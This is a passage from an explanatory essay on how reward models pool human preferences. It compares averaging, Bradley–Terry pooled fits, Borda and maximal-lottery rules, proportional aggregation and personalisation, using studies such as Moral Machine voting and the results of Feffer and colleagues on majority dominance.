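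In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This weakens the defence of the average. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the mean of many noisy raters would approach the values they share. But when careless or undecided raters tend to err in the same direction, the mean shifts that way too, and adding more raters doesn't correct it. It also isn't obvious that the consistent raters are right, since someone who rates everything as harmful is perfectly consistent.

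### Do nearly identical directions mean nearly identical people?

In Reward Basis Decomposition, the direction used to score answers for each rater is very similar to the direction shared by all raters. This looks like evidence that the average describes everyone.

The method was bound to produce some of that similarity, because Eldagla and colleagues penalised personal deviations from the shared direction. In a separate check with a single basis reward function, a rater whose tastes opposed the group's could have a negative total weight, which would reverse every prediction. This happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits (200 raters, each fitted five times), but the same penalty also makes such reversals less likely.

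Personal deviations didn't improve accuracy even without the penalty. This is better evidence that the shared weights predict most people's choices, though the raters' values could still differ.

The shared direction also describes the group poorly, since two halves of the same pool of raters gave such different versions of it. Eldagla and colleagues tried to put the direction into words by comparing it with directions for 11 concepts, such as confidence and helpfulness. The closest match was confidence, with a cosine of 0.077. That is well above what a random direction would give, but confidence accounts for only 0.6% of the shared direction's squared length.

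Even these matches depend on which language model wrote the examples that define a concept. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples from the same instructions and compared the resulting directions. The two directions for formatting had a cosine of 0.93, while those for repetition had a cosine of −0.25, so the same group could seem to dislike repetition under one definition and like it under the other.

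To find out how alike the raters are, researchers would need several people to judge the same pairs, and some of them to judge those pairs again later.

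## Can the average speak for the group?

An average can be a fair way to decide for a group even if it describes no one in it. A town's residents may accept a budget that none of them would have drawn up. Whether people should accept pooled preference weights in the same way depends on how the weights affect those who disagree with them.

### Averaging the voters of Moral Machine

The fullest proposal for deciding by average weights concerns self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Each dilemma offers two outcomes, and the system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women, male athletes or dogs affected and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

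The researchers had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. They fitted a separate list of weights to each voter, using a model closely related to Bradley–Terry, and took the arithmetic mean of the lists. A car facing a dilemma would score each outcome with the mean weights and choose the highest-scoring one. They intended this method only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

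Averaging in advance saves time, since a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that many common voting rules would accept the same outcome once the mean weights stand in for the population. The rules agree because averaging removes all disagreement except random noise around a single set of tastes, so the result doesn't settle the old argument about which rule is fairest. Dora, Emil and Farah have a mean weight for formality of +0.33, so these rules would all accept the formal answer once the mean had replaced them, even though 59% of the choices the three actually make go to the informal one.

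To find out how much averaging loses, the researchers compared the averaged model's decisions with the results of a vote among the individual models. The vote used the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures show that the mean summarises the fitted models well, but they don't show how well those models represent the voters. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, and the researchers had no record of how the real voters would have decided the test dilemmas. In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the method found the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. Moral Machine has more features than either simulation and fewer comparisons per voter. With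 so few comparisons, the size of a voter's fitted weights, and therefore the voter's influence on the mean, may depend partly on when the fitting stopped.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters. They also mention later work that predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, as hierarchical Bayes does. Another project asked a few dozen people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity to say who should receive donations. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of these participants predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

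### The case for adding up preferences

A group needs a reason to follow even a perfect average of its members' preferences. The best-known reason comes from a theorem in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). The theorem assumes that each individual, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently among gambles, in the sense of expected utility theory. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

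If a coin toss decides between two answers, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the answers, and the group's utility for the toss must be halfway between its own two values. The assumption about indifference means that the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. The formula that combines them must therefore give the halfway value for every such toss, which requires it to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant.

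The result carries over to factorised reward models if a person's reward counts as their utility. Suppose person u has influence a_u in the sum. Then

Σ a_u (w_u · φ) = (Σ a_u w_u) · φ

so adding up people's rewards is the same as adding up their preference weights. The population mean is the special case in which everyone has the same influence.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much influence each person should have. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten leaves them describing the same choices among gambles, but gives her ten times as much influence on the sum. Equal influence therefore makes sense only if strengths of preference can be compared between people, so that one unit means as much for Ana as for Ben. According to Harsanyi, whether each person's influence has an objective basis or rests on value judgements depends on how much we know about the individuals.

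Comparisons between answers don't provide this knowledge, because the size of a fitted weight also reflects how consistently a person chooses. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a system for allocating kidneys, though their own average is open to much the same one. They point out that if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

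Some people would reject summing utilities even if they could measure everyone's. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Adding utilities gives the same total for both answers. Multiplying them ranks the equal answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Anyone who prefers the equal answer has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions or deny that his utilities measure how well off people are.

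### What a minority gets

If 30% of people disagree with the other 70%, averaging everyone's preferences gives the minority its way in fewer than 30% of disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) prove this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* for two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights. They assume that each person's vector of weights has length 1 and that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

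Under these conditions, the minority's share of disputes is the fraction of the way that the average turns from the majority's direction towards the minority's. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

| Angle between the two groups' weights | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

The more the groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins. A defender of the average could reply that it was never meant to guarantee a fixed share. If everyone's weights are on the same scale, the minority wins exactly those disputes in which its total gain would exceed the majority's total loss. When the two groups want exact opposites, members of both groups care equally about the outcome, so the larger group always has more at stake in total.

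This defence assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Suppose 70% of people care only about warmth and 30% only about formality. If everyone reports honestly, the average weights are 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for formality. But the majority can pretend to dislike formality, reporting weights of 0.90 for warmth and −0.43 for formality. The average is then 0.63 for warmth and zero for formality, which ranks answers exactly as the majority wants. The minority cannot do better than reporting honestly, even though its preferences then have no effect on the ranking.

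Neither group can now do better by changing its report, and neither chooses its report at random, so this is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute at any such equilibrium. One exists unless the groups are close to exact opposites, and the range of angles without one grows as the groups become more equal in size. With a minority of 30%, an equilibrium exists up to about 155°. Beyond that angle, whatever the groups report, at least one of them could do better by changing its report.

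Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't have to conspire, provided they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Real raters rarely know either. They also submit choices rather than weights, so they would have to work out which choices produce the weights they want. But ordinary preference weights have no fixed length, so even a lone rater can gain influence by choosing more consistently than her real preferences warrant.

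Developers could try to discourage dishonesty by charging raters. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters state a probability for each answer instead of picking one, and they design charges that make honesty each rater's best strategy. Their proof assumes that raters weigh the charge against how far the group's opinion ends up from their own. Such charges might suit paid contractors, but they are hard to impose on users who click a thumbs-up button. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation as unsolved.

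### The vote hidden in ordinary training

Most developers never average anyone's weights. The pooled fit that they use instead also amounts to a voting rule. To state which one, fix a prompt and a set of possible answers. The Borda score of answer y is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen answer from the set:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

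Under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The training data must show the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, the model must be able to give each answer any reward, and the best-fitting rewards must be finite. Halpern and colleagues trace this theorem through a line of work going back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

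The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference, which gives

Borda(y) = average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′))

In other words, the model's predicted win rate for each answer matches its actual win rate. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

A high Borda score isn't the same as majority support. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Each person's favourite colour gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none:

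| Colour | Two people rank it | Three people rank it | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1st | 2nd | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| Blue | 3rd | 1st | 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Green | 2nd | 3rd | 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences gives red the highest reward, about 0.31 above blue's, even though three of the five people put blue first. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40%. All five people prefer red to green, which raises red's reward, and the model has to use that same reward when it compares red with blue.

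If green is removed, blue wins by three votes to two. So the presence of green, which nobody prefers to red, decides whether red beats blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The model almost always answered "red" when given all three colours and "blue" when given only red and blue.

Borda's choice can be defended. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last, and those two may dislike blue far more than the other three dislike red. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability and note the usual complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The result's dependence on green is harder to defend, because chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding more of them to the comparisons can change how a pooled model ranks the other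 answers.

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions, and this can make matters worse. When the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the pooled fit can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen when fitting the rest of the data shifts the shared weights towards the wrong ranking. The mean of the raters' true weights always ranks the unanimously preferred answer higher.

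### Other ways to combine preferences

The alternatives differ most in what they give a minority. Suppose 70% of people want one kind of answer in every conversation and 30% want another, and everybody gets a reward of 1 from the kind they want and 0 from the other:

| Rule | Answers of the kind the 30% want |
|---|---|
| Population mean | None, unless their preference is more than 2.3 times as strong |
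| Pooled fit | None |
| Maximal lottery | None |
| Proportional rule | 30% |
| One random person's weights | All or none, with a 30% chance of all |
| Maximising the worst-off group's reward | 50% |

A proportional rule keeps track of past decisions so that a group with 30% of voters gets its way in about 30% of them, as long as its members agree. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) tested several such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. They fitted one model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, each with 100 options chosen to make the models disagree. For comparison, they trained one model on an equal number of answers from every country.

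The combined model made the same decision as a simple vote count in 84% of rounds. Equal data from each country did not give the countries proportional influence. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly, and the countries near the bottom did better. But each voter was a model of a whole country, so the test did not measure how minorities within countries fared.

These proportional rules can at best match the average satisfaction from choosing the option with the most votes in every round, which is the highest possible. Chandak and colleagues also point out that under any proportional rule of this kind, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. One of their rules requires every vote in advance and another requires the number of decisions, but a third can make each decision as it comes up.

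Proportionality makes more sense when the same people live with a series of decisions, as in a department that hires someone every year. In a private conversation, only one person sees the answer, so she gains little if the 30% of answers she likes go to other people.

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat the lottery in a majority comparison on average. In the colour example, it picks blue every time. Randomness matters only when majorities form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model towards the maximal lottery for such a group, and it named each colour about a third of the time. With ordinary training, the model settled on one colour arbitrarily.

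There is also a mathematical argument for this rule. Suppose everybody's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how sharply people's choices reflect them. When η is large, the best answer's total reward can be up to about η/2 times that of the maximal lottery. As Halpern and colleagues explain, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as large. However, a maximal lottery does not account for how strongly people feel, and a fixed majority of 51% gets its favourite answer every time.

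Another approach fits a reward model to each group and then trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an earlier experiment with this method, in which most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The minority did badly when it supplied only a small part of the data, and came close to parity only when it supplied about 20%. The method is meant to protect small groups, but it works poorly when there is too little data to learn what they want. Mukherjee and colleagues improved the results by having all the groups share basis reward functions, as individuals do in LoRe.

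Finding the worst-off group requires even stronger assumptions about how rewards compare between people than adding up their rewards does. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues fix the reward levels by assuming a particular form for the reward, and we can't tell from people's choices whether those levels are right.

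### When a starting point becomes a decision

A self-driving car's choice affects its passengers and any pedestrians in its way, and none of them can ask for different weights at that moment, so the objections to averaging apply fully. With a personalised reward model, however, Ben's weights affect only the answers he sees. If the model adapts well, three of the five people in the colour example end up with blue and two with red, and it no longer matters which colour wins the vote.

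Personalisation also gives raters less reason to misrepresent their preferences. A rater who pretends to dislike formality makes her own reward model less accurate, because it learns from the same choices, and she gains only some influence over the first answers that strangers receive. That influence could still appeal to a company selling a product or a group promoting a cause.

These objections matter less with each choice a person makes. In the earlier single-weight example, the pool's share of a new user's weight fell to a tenth after 36 observations. But the pool still determines the entire reward model for people who never give feedback, and nearly all of it when a method adapts in very small steps.

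Developers may also deliberately use the shared weights for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights predicted real people's choices no better than the shared weights did, so skipping personalisation to save effort could be reasonable. The developer would then be using weights chosen as a first guess to settle every disagreement between users, and would need to justify the pooling method as a way of making collective decisions.

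Some first replies matter too much to treat as guesses that can be corrected later. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and gets a religious answer when she wanted a secular one, or the reverse, adapting later won't change how that reply felt. For a message like this, an answer that few people would strongly object to may be a better default than the one that scores highest on average, even if the same caution would make other replies bland.

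Developers may also want to limit how far users can move from the shared starting point. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it. Under such a limit, the shared weights would still influence everyone's answers, however many choices a user makes.
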